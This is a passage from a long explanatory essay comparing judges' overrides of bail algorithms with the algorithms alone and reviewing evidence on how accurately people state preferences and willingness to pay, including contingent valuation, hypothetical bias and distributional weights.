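Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will release more risky people even if she is excellent at telling who is risky. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the likely rate among the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. In this comparison, a judge who overrode the algorithm only because she was more lenient would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

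This comparison comes close to testing a preference-only system on one narrow decision. The judge would still choose how many people to release, based on how she weighs liberty against misconduct, and the algorithm would choose whom to release.

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. The rate of misconduct under the algorithm is therefore partly unknown. To estimate it, the researchers used the fact that defendants get whichever judge is on shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

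1. Take every defendant whose risk score is below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants she released and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them, and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone in the group. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group, including people whom real judges jailed.
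4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

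The estimates also imply that the people the judges jailed were less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have done so. The 170 people they jailed would therefore have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among the people they released. The margin of error is wide, but judges who were good at spotting risk would produce the opposite pattern. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. It would still have raised the number of cases.

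To check whether the judges were pursuing a different goal, the researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer across races, so the less accurate ones did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness. But this test does not account for other reasons to release a man, such as children who depend on him, so it measures how well judges predict misconduct and not whether they protect the person affected.

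### What the better judges knew

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. To find out how the two groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so something outside those facts was helping them. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that whatever else they used made their decisions worse on balance.

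In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases for a while, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The evidence for these motives is weaker than the evidence for the main result because it relies on the judges' own reports and a rough division of them into two groups.

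The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail. Most of the judges' private information was therefore in the report, such as a description of the charges or a note that the defendant was homeless. The traffic engineer can visit the bend, talk to the people who live there and notice a hedge that hides oncoming cars. Her overrides could be much better than a bail judge's, although gathering more facts can also mean finding more irrelevant ones.

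### A trial that favoured the judge

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable view of algorithms through a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores defendants on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. It led to a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature. The same judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided the other half without it. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are provisional.

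Seeing the algorithm's recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, perhaps partly because the judge could point to the recommendation if a decision turned out badly. But seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if it had. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. In those cases the judge had released the defendant on a signature bond, so the researchers could see whether a new arrest followed. The results were unknown only where the judge had imposed cash bail and the PSA would not have, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases.

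Following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly preventing more new crime. The total number of mistakes wouldn't have been clearly higher, so which did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that is now far behind the best, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

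These results don't necessarily contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with its original decision threshold, the level of predicted risk above which it recommends cash bail. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the algorithm released as many people as each judge did. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released.

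| | Given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released, then arrested | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm, original threshold | 40 | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Algorithm, higher threshold | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes than the judge with its original threshold, but fewer when the threshold is set so that it gives cash bail to as many people as the judge does. It ranks people better than the judge in both cases, but whoever chose the original threshold made it too strict. The Dane County results could fit this pattern, though nobody has shown that they do.

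Other differences may also matter. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times, while the PSA is a national instrument. The judge in Dane County may also have been as good as the best 10% of judges in the other study.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a survey of six bail algorithms. Given one defendant who would commit misconduct and one who wouldn't, the algorithms gave the first a higher risk score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves plenty of room for a well-informed person to help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between people and algorithms have produced mixed results, and that giving judges algorithmic advice has so far had modest effects at most.

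Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known estimate in favour of algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on several years of bail cases in New York City. They estimated that if the model had chosen whom to release, the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 25% while jailing the same number. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The figures come from a simulation that compares the model with judges who didn't have its advice, so they don't show what would happen if judges could override it.

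### Allowing only the good overrides

If one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, a court could let only those judges override it, but it would first have to identify them. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city released about 500 people in three and a half years. With a misconduct rate of 16%, luck alone would typically move a judge's rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and by more than 3 points about one time in twenty. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm was 2.4 points, so a court that barred every judge who looked worse than the algorithm from overriding it would bar some who are actually better and miss some who are worse.

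A judge's past performance still helps predict their later performance. Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases, after adjusting for chance. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were skilled, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

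Frequent overrides can be a warning sign in other fields. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied companies that tested job applicants and let managers override the test's recommendations. Managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires. The skilled and unskilled bail judges, by contrast, overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so limiting the number of overrides wouldn't have distinguished between them.

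Online shops can test overrides much faster because they make many decisions and see the results within days. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), by Tobias Huelden, Vitalijs Jascisens, Lars Roemheld and colleagues, reports two field experiments covering about 700,000 products at a large European online retailer, where staff could change prices set by an algorithm. Some kinds of change improved the company's results and others harmed them. The researchers could predict which changes were likely to help, so the company could block the rest and still benefit from what its staff knew.

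That arrangement is better than trusting every override or forbidding them all, but it needs a lot of feedback. The road barrier would prevent one death every twenty years, so the city could never tell from deaths on one bend whether the engineer was right to reject it. The city would have to pool her decisions across hundreds of bends and count something more common, such as minor crashes.

### People and AI together

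Supporters of keeping a person in the loop often hope that the person and the algorithm together will do better than either would alone. Collins gives the example of freestyle chess, in which teams of people and computers beat the best chess software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked for this effect across experiments with generative AI. They built a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts and combines their results, and adds new studies as they appear. By 26 October 2026 it had gathered 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two groups) from 420 papers.

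To compare experiments that score performance differently, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ typical spread of individual scores

The formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people average 60 on a test when working alone and 65.3 with AI, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10, g is 0.53. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average advantage of this size for people working with AI over people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it.

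However, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.35. On the same test, if the AI alone scored 70, a person working with it would score about 66.5. This result rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, the gap shrank to −0.20. Their 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with values of 0.64 and −0.23.

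So a company that measures only whether AI helps its staff may conclude that the partnership works, even when the AI would have done better alone. In other cases the person would have done better without the AI. The benchmark is also demanding, because it assumes that someone knows beforehand which of the two is better at the task.

Results vary widely around the averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to the effect in any particular hospital or court. The automated method may also have added errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, although a second AI model found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

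People gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. The AI's advantage was larger in decision tasks than in creative ones. As AI gets better, there will be fewer tasks in which a person is likely to improve its answer by changing it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that dividing the work between people and AI, for example by having them handle different parts of a task, was associated with larger gains over people alone and better results relative to whichever performed better alone. This is encouraging for preference-only systems, which also divide the work, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

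Even a firm result from these experiments would leave the main claim for preference-only systems untested, because the researchers decided what counted as good performance. In a preference-only system, people's answers decide that, so an algorithm could score perfectly on the goal it was given and still produce a result that nobody wanted. A direct test would let one group set goals and another override individual decisions, then later ask the people affected which decisions they would keep.

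## How accurately can people state their preferences and willingness to pay?

In a preference-only system, nobody can correct a badly stated preference later, so people's mistakes about what they want carry through to the decisions. The size of these mistakes depends on the question. People do worst when they have to name a price for something they never buy. In a well-known survey, respondents said they would pay about $80 to save birds, whether it was 2,000 birds or 200,000. People do much better when they choose between two things they know, though even then about one choice in six may contradict what they said earlier.

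### Four ways to find out what people want

The most direct method is to ask people the maximum they would pay. Economists call this contingent valuation when they use it for something without a market, such as clean air. They can also ask each person whether they would pay a given price, and vary the price between people. They then estimate the average willingness to pay from how quickly the share of people who say yes falls as the price rises.

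A ranking puts options in order. In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two options is better, and sometimes by how much, as the jurors who compared software projects did. Each comparison is easy, but 50 options make 1,225 pairs, so an algorithm has to estimate most of the answers. Marketing researchers often have a shopper choose several times among products that differ in price and features, then use a statistical model to estimate what each feature is worth to her. If she is as likely to choose a desk that costs $480 and arrives this Friday as the same desk for $455 four days later, the faster delivery is worth $25 to her.

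Researchers can also infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose a worker takes a job that pays $800 a year more than a similar one but adds 1 in 10,000 to her yearly risk of death. Her choice implies a value of at most 10,000 × $800 = $8 million for each death avoided. But she may not know about the risk or may have had no other offer, and then her choice reveals little about how much she values safety.

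### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Exxon paid for the bird survey as part of research into contingent valuation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the company expected the authorities to use this method to put a price on the damage in the legal dispute that followed. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked three groups of people at shopping malls what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. They told each group a different number of birds that would be saved.

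| Birds saved | People asked | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The $8 difference between the first and last groups could easily be due to chance. Individual answers varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −$21 to +$37. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

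Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, but William Desvousges wrote in a preface to the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion survey compared preventing harm from small oil spills with preventing harm from all spills and produced similar results.

Defenders of contingent valuation have some good replies. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" to about 2%, so all three numbers may have sounded small. Kevin Boyle, another of the original researchers, writes in a foreword to the same edition that each person saw only one number, whereas a shopper can compare the alternatives before buying. Answers tend to vary more with size when a survey shows several levels side by side, although Boyle cites evidence that such surveys may also overstate willingness to pay by more.

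Critics claimed that few tests had used separate groups to value different amounts of a good, apart from those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but the economist Richard Carson countered in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30. The question is still open for some kinds of damage. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis gave an ambiguous answer. A survey can also pass the usual statistical test and still be a poor guide. If people would pay 10% more for a hundred times as many birds, a big enough sample will detect the difference, but the price per bird will still depend almost entirely on how many birds the question mentions.

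A city that surveys its residents about road safety could have the same problem. Suppose residents say they would pay $80 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the same amount to cut it by 1 in a million. The first answer implies a value of $8 million per death avoided, and the second implies $80 million. Whoever chose the size of the risk reduction for the questionnaire would then have more influence over the city's roads than any resident.

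### Stated and real payments

People also tend to overstate what they would pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers compare what people say they would pay with what they pay when real money is at stake. The real-money version needs a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Under one common rule, a buyer says a mug is worth $6 to her, and then a computer draws a random price. If the price is $4, she buys the mug for $4, and if it is $7, she can't buy it. As in a second-price auction, her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays.

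*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* collected 83 comparisons, from 28 studies, of what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. The mean ratio was 2.60 because a few studies found very large gaps, one of them 25-fold. The gap also grew with the amount. In the paper's simplest model, people who say they would pay $7.18 actually pay about $3.89, while people who say $26.55 pay about $10.24.

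Reviews differ on how much people overstate their willingness to pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate it by a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies.

The differences between these estimates are large enough to change a decision. If the residents' $80 is 21% too high, the corrected figure is $66. If it is 35% too high, the figure is $59, just below the $60 needed to justify the cost of the road barrier. If it is twice the true amount, the figure is $40. The city has no obvious way to find out which correction is right, because nobody sells reductions in risk on a particular bend.

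Real payments can also understate what people are willing to pay for things they share. If the city asked for donations towards the barrier, a resident who valued it at $80 might give $10 and hope that her neighbours paid for the rest. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments equal true willingness to pay, so some of the gap they attribute to exaggeration may come from people who paid less than they were willing to.

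The reviews seem to disagree about whether choices measure willingness to pay more accurately than stated prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from choices among products, overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct methods did, although pricing textbooks often advise against asking people directly what they would pay. Murphy and colleagues found that choice-based methods had less bias. But they count a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct method. Both results could be right if simple yes-or-no questions work well and complicated product comparisons do not.

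### Paying to get something and accepting money to lose it

A person's price for something also depends on whether they already have it. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some participants in an experiment. Typically, the owners wanted about $7 for a mug, while people without one would pay about $3. Averaged over many studies, the amount people would accept to give something up is about 3.3 times the amount they would pay to get it. The gap is larger for public goods than for ordinary ones, and it persists when people trade with real money.

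This means a preference-only system could reject both building something and removing it once built. Suppose each resident would pay $50 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000. That is below the $60 break-even, so the city wouldn't build the barrier. Now suppose the barrier already exists, and the city asks how much each resident would accept to have their risk increase by the same amount. At the average ratio they would ask for $165, which is well above $60, so the city would keep the barrier.

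In surveys reported in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, 4,000 American adults priced lotteries with real money at stake. Their buying and selling prices were weakly correlated at best, so what someone would pay for a lottery did little to predict what they would accept for it. The city therefore couldn't correct for the gap between the two by dividing every asking price by 3.3. The surveys also showed little sign that the gap was caused by loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is the usual explanation.

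### Applicants who misreport their rankings

Under deferred acceptance, the matching method used for medical residencies, an applicant who can list every place she wants can't do better than to rank them honestly. Many applicants still submit false rankings. *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* examines the 2014 and 2015 matches for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, some of which offered both funded and unfunded places. The researchers could check 704 of the lists for one blatant kind of false ranking, in which an applicant ranks an unfunded place above a funded place in the same programme. They found it in 137 of those lists, or 19.5%.

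These applicants were well educated, and the figure leaves out less obvious false rankings. Some may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances. The mistake makes no difference if the applicant wouldn't have won the funded place anyway, but it can lose a strong applicant a scholarship. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, about a quarter to a half of participants gave false rankings under deferred acceptance, and even more did so under Boston's old system.

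False rankings also mislead anyone who later uses them as data. A planner who assumed the Israeli lists were truthful would conclude that a fifth of these applicants preferred not to receive the money.

An honest ranking may also be incomplete. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, the online workers mostly moved their favourites to the top of the 50 tasks and left the rest unsorted. The MBA students had stronger incentives, since their ranking of company projects determined what they would work on for a semester. They had days to complete it, but they also left much of the list unsorted. The order of the 40th and 41st items on such a list is noise, even if an algorithm treats it as a real preference.

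### Can students describe the timetable they want?

The Wharton business school used to allocate popular courses through an auction with play money. Eric Budish designed an alternative in which students report how much they value each course and a computer sets prices in play money. Students have nearly equal budgets, and each gets the timetable they can afford that ranks highest according to their report. In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), Budish and Judd Kessler tested whether students could report their preferences accurately enough for this design to work.

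The 132 Wharton students in the experiment gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100. They could also add or subtract points for pairs of courses, for example because two courses covered the same material. The computer added up the points to score every possible timetable. The researchers then showed students pairs of complete timetables and asked which they preferred.

About 84% of these choices agreed with the scores, and the rest contradicted them. Many of the contradictions may have come from students ignoring the pair adjustments, since most students made few or none. A contradiction doesn't show which answer was wrong, but the choice is probably more accurate because choosing between two timetables is much easier than scoring 25 courses.

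The errors reduced the benefits of the new system. According to the students' reported values, it almost eliminated envy (preferring someone else's timetable to one's own). When students compared the timetables directly, 31% envied somebody under the new system and 42% did under the auction. The new system still did better than the auction, and Wharton adopted it in 2013.

The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can work despite errors in stated preferences, at least when the alternative also has serious flaws. Wharton's auction required students to work out what they wanted and also guess what others would bid. But the students knew the courses, were choosing for themselves and would soon live with the result, advantages that residents lack when they put a price on a 1 in 100,000 risk.

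### Choosing the algorithm itself

People may also have to decide which algorithm should act for them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested how well they can judge the difference. The analysis covers 284 Americans, who went through these steps:

1. Each participant answered a question that measured their attitude to risk.
2. They chose 20 times from lists of ten gambles, each of which could pay $0, $5 or $10. In ten of the rounds, an algorithm ordered the list by what suited the participant best. In the other ten, a second algorithm also favoured gambles that were cheap for the platform to provide. Participants saw only the labels "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".
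3. They received $1, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents.

The platform's algorithm lowered the value of the gambles participants chose from its lists by about $0.70 on average. But only one of the last ten rounds could count for payment, so spending the whole dollar bought an extra 50% chance of a $0.70 improvement, which is worth $0.35. On money alone, every participant's best choice was to spend nothing.

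Participants spent an average of $0.14 on getting the better algorithm, with spending on the worse one counted as negative. This was too much, and the better algorithm didn't save them time either, since they took about 18 seconds a round with both. People who had gained more from the better algorithm hardly paid more for it. Each extra dollar of gain per choice was associated with paying about 8 cents more, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This weak relationship would be unremarkable if everyone had correctly paid nothing, but people did pay. Schleef suggests that they had a rough impression of which list was nicer to choose from.

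The experiment also illustrates a problem with inferring preferences from behaviour. People most often chose the gamble at the top of the list under both algorithms, even when the platform's interests had influenced the ranking. An algorithm that learned people's tastes from those choices would partly learn the order in which the platform had listed the gambles. Schleef notes that real platforms may have the same difficulty producing unbiased rankings from old purchase records. The problem would be worse if the lists also changed what people wanted.

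People may not want an algorithm to follow their preferences, even if it does so accurately. Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a colleague let people delegate choices between lotteries. Most people readily delegated to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that was designed to pick what their earlier choices suggested they would want, while avoiding obvious mistakes. After a round in which they won nothing, people were more likely to abandon the second algorithm, but not the first.

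Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices didn't explain most of the difference. Perhaps people trusted a simple goal more than a machine's interpretation of their past choices, or had a low opinion of those choices. Either would be a problem for preference-only systems, which are attractive only if people want a system to act on their preferences. But lotteries have an obvious alternative goal, which is to win as much money as possible. There is no such simple goal when choosing a dentist or a holiday.

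### Preferences that people construct while choosing

Many psychologists think that people often have no true price in mind and construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. We have so far spoken of errors, as if everyone had a true price and reported it badly.

The classic evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. One of their pairs of bets was like this:

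- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. An algorithm would give these people the long shot if it collected prices and the safe bet if it collected pairwise comparisons.

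Irrelevant numbers can also affect how much people are willing to pay. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked MBA students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then asked the most they would pay for each. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. This is an extreme case, as the average effect across 53 experiments is moderate.

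The students' prices were arbitrary, but almost all the students sensibly offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In the rest of the evidence, too, people's comparisons of familiar things are far more reliable than their prices for unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for a system that needs prices, because a sensible ranking of safety projects can't determine whether any of them is worth the money.

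### Better questions, practice and conversation

If people construct their preferences, the questioner can help them do it carefully. To reduce exaggeration in surveys, researchers have reminded people of their budget and of other things they could buy, warned them beforehand that most people overstate what they would pay, or counted a yes only if the person was sure of it. Boyle's foreword to the bird study describes evidence that these methods help. Murphy and colleagues are more cautious, because such corrections made a clear difference in only some of their statistical models. Even a correction that brings the average answer closer to what people really pay may not make anyone more sensitive to the number of birds.

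Practice seems to help too. John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports cards were much less reluctant than novices to part with something they had just received. More generally, the gap between buying and selling prices is smaller for people who are used to valuing the good in real markets. But people get this practice by buying something often and seeing the results quickly, which they don't do with road barriers. A city could instead show residents what their answers imply. For example, it could tell a resident that, at her figure, it would build barriers on 40 bends and raise her taxes by $120, then ask whether she wanted to change her answer.

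Deliberation can change people's stated willingness to pay. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas brought customers together to read balanced material, question experts and discuss energy policy in small groups. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The later answers were better informed, but this doesn't make them better predictions of what customers would pay, because agreeing to a higher bill in a room full of engaged neighbours is still hypothetical. If a weekend of discussion can change this many answers, a survey without discussion may record answers that people would abandon after thinking about them more.

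Language models could provide some of this help cheaply. A written description of someone's preferences also covers options that a ranking would miss. Rusak and colleagues give the example of someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids pits. A model can use that description to rank apples above bananas and bananas above cherries, and to add dates to the ranking if they become an option later.

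Their experiment with online workers is one of the larger tests of this idea, and it shows how hard the idea is to check. The workers earned a bonus if their description fitted the ranking they then produced, but they left most of that ranking unsorted. The model's scores agreed better with the rankings of workers who had put more effort into sorting. That could mean that the model was right and the rankings made with less effort were wrong, or that careful people also write better descriptions. The workers also wrote their descriptions without help, so the experiment tested how well a model interprets what people say, not whether a conversation would help them work out what they want.

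In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues used a language model to question people about matters such as which articles they liked to read, and then to predict their later judgements from the answers. These predictions were often better than those based on instructions that people wrote by themselves, and people found answering the questions no more tiring than writing instructions.

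In 2025, Ermis Soumalias and colleagues tried language models as stand-ins for students in course allocation and found that the models could improve the efficiency of the result by up to 20%. The students were simulated, and each had a true value for every timetable, so the researchers could measure errors exactly. Real students may have no such values to measure errors against.

Models have improved since these experiments, so they probably misread descriptions less often now. But a better model can also steer people more effectively. If an irrelevant number can triple what people will pay for a keyboard, residents may say they would pay more for road safety when a chatbot mentions $100 early in the conversation than when it mentions $40. Human interviewers could have the same effect, but a city would employ many of them and their effects would partly cancel out, whereas a single chatbot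 would push every resident's answer in the same direction.

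## Is willingness to pay a fair measure of what matters?

Even if everyone could state their willingness to pay perfectly, a city that followed their answers would give more say to people with more money, because a rich person can offer more for something she wants less. Economists could correct for this if they agreed on how much more a dollar matters to a poor person, but they don't. Other objections would remain even if everyone had the same income. Some philosophers think a price is the wrong way to value an old forest or a stranger's safety, and some AI researchers doubt that preferences of any kind are a good enough guide.

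### The case for money

A vote records which option someone wants, but not how strongly. Suppose three households would each pay $10 to keep a street open to cars, and two would each pay $100 to close it. The street stays open by three votes to two, although closing it is worth $200 in total to the two households and keeping it open is worth only $30 in total to the other three. If the two households closed the street and paid each of the other three $20, all five would be better off.

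Willingness to pay also relies on the residents' own values instead of an official's. The economist Amartya Sen, a critic of the standard method, accepts that it responds to what individuals want. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that governments have more reason than private people to state explicitly how they value things, since others may legitimately ask why they chose one project over another. Being explicit makes it harder to push through a decision that people would reject if they saw the reasons for it. But it can also prevent a useful agreement, because councillors who would never agree on why a road needs a barrier may still agree to build it.

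### Winners who could compensate losers

Closing the street passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. So the two households don't have to pay anyone the $20. If they don't, the other three each lose something they value at $10.

Sen considers the compensation test either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone gains and nobody needs the test. If they don't, it's hard to see why the losers should regard the change as an improvement. Sen gives the example of India's Narmada Dam, which would bring water to a great many people but flood the homes of many others, who were unhappy with the compensation on offer.

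Defenders of willingness to pay reply that gains and losses even out over many decisions, and that a government can help the poor more cheaply through taxes than by choosing worse projects. But gains and losses won't even out if the same people can always offer more, and taxes help the poor only if the government redistributes the money.

The test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another can pass the test, and the move back can then pass it too, because the first move changes who is rich and therefore how much people would pay.

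### $200 from a poor person, $1,000 from a rich one

Suppose a city can afford one new pedestrian crossing, and two people each want it outside their home. One earns $20,000 a year and would pay $200 for it. The other earns $200,000 and would pay $1,000. If the city decides by willingness to pay, the second person gets the crossing, although their offer is 0.5% of their income and the first person's is 1%.

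To compare how much the two would benefit, economists need an assumption about how income affects wellbeing. A common one is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing 1% of income hurts equally at any level. The most someone would pay is the amount at which the loss of money exactly cancels the benefit of the crossing. Their benefits are therefore:

- Poorer person: ln(20,000) − ln(19,800) ≈ 0.0101
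- Richer person: ln(200,000) − ln(199,000) ≈ 0.0050

The poorer person would gain about twice as much, but the city builds the crossing for the richer one.

Distributional weights correct for this by multiplying each person's dollars by a number that falls as income rises:

weight = (person's income ÷ median income)^(−ε)

The exponent ε is a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An ε of 0 means that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and an ε of 1 corresponds to the logarithm. With a median income of $60,000, the offers become:

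| ε | Poorer person's weight | Richer person's weight | Poorer person's weighted offer | Richer person's weighted offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 0.43 | $432 | $431 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | $600 | $300 |
| 1.4 | 4.66 | 0.19 | $931 | $185 |

The poorer person wins if ε is above about 0.7. In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget set ε at 1.4 in guidance for federal agencies, though the Trump administration revoked the version for regulations in 2025. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, Kip Viscusi calls the weights a "stark departure" from earlier practice and complains that the guidance put the formula in footnotes.

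Data alone cannot determine the right value of ε. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that there is no objective way to compare two people's wellbeing and that every method of estimating the effect of income relies on strong assumptions, so someone has to choose the weights by judgement. This is a fair criticism, but leaving out the weights amounts to choosing an ε of 0, which is harder to defend than most alternatives. The practical obstacles also seem manageable. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) describes a way for many agencies to calculate weights without starting from scratch.

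Some people would go further than correcting for the value of a dollar and give extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off. Matthew Adler's *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights* compares a formula that does this with a utilitarian one, which counts equal gains in wellbeing equally. If wellbeing follows the logarithm of income, the utilitarian formula makes the poorer person's claim to the crossing about twice as strong. The other formula makes it stronger still, by an amount that depends on how much one objects to inequality.

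Weights do have a technical advantage. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* argues that simply adding up willingness to pay can produce inconsistent rankings in any unit, including years of healthy life, and finds that weights based on an explicit formula for social welfare always avoid this problem.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff would object to using willingness to pay even if everyone earned the same. In *The Economy of the Earth*, he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike in the wilderness, but nearly all thought building the resort would be wrong. Their willingness to pay as consumers would have favoured a resort that they opposed as citizens.

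An economist could ask the students what they would pay to stop the resort and subtract that from its benefits. A review of another of Sagoff's books, *Price, Principle and the Environment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why he rejects this approach. He opposes cutting down old forests because he thinks it is wrong, not because he would benefit from keeping them. If economists define welfare as getting what one prefers, they count his principle as a personal benefit.

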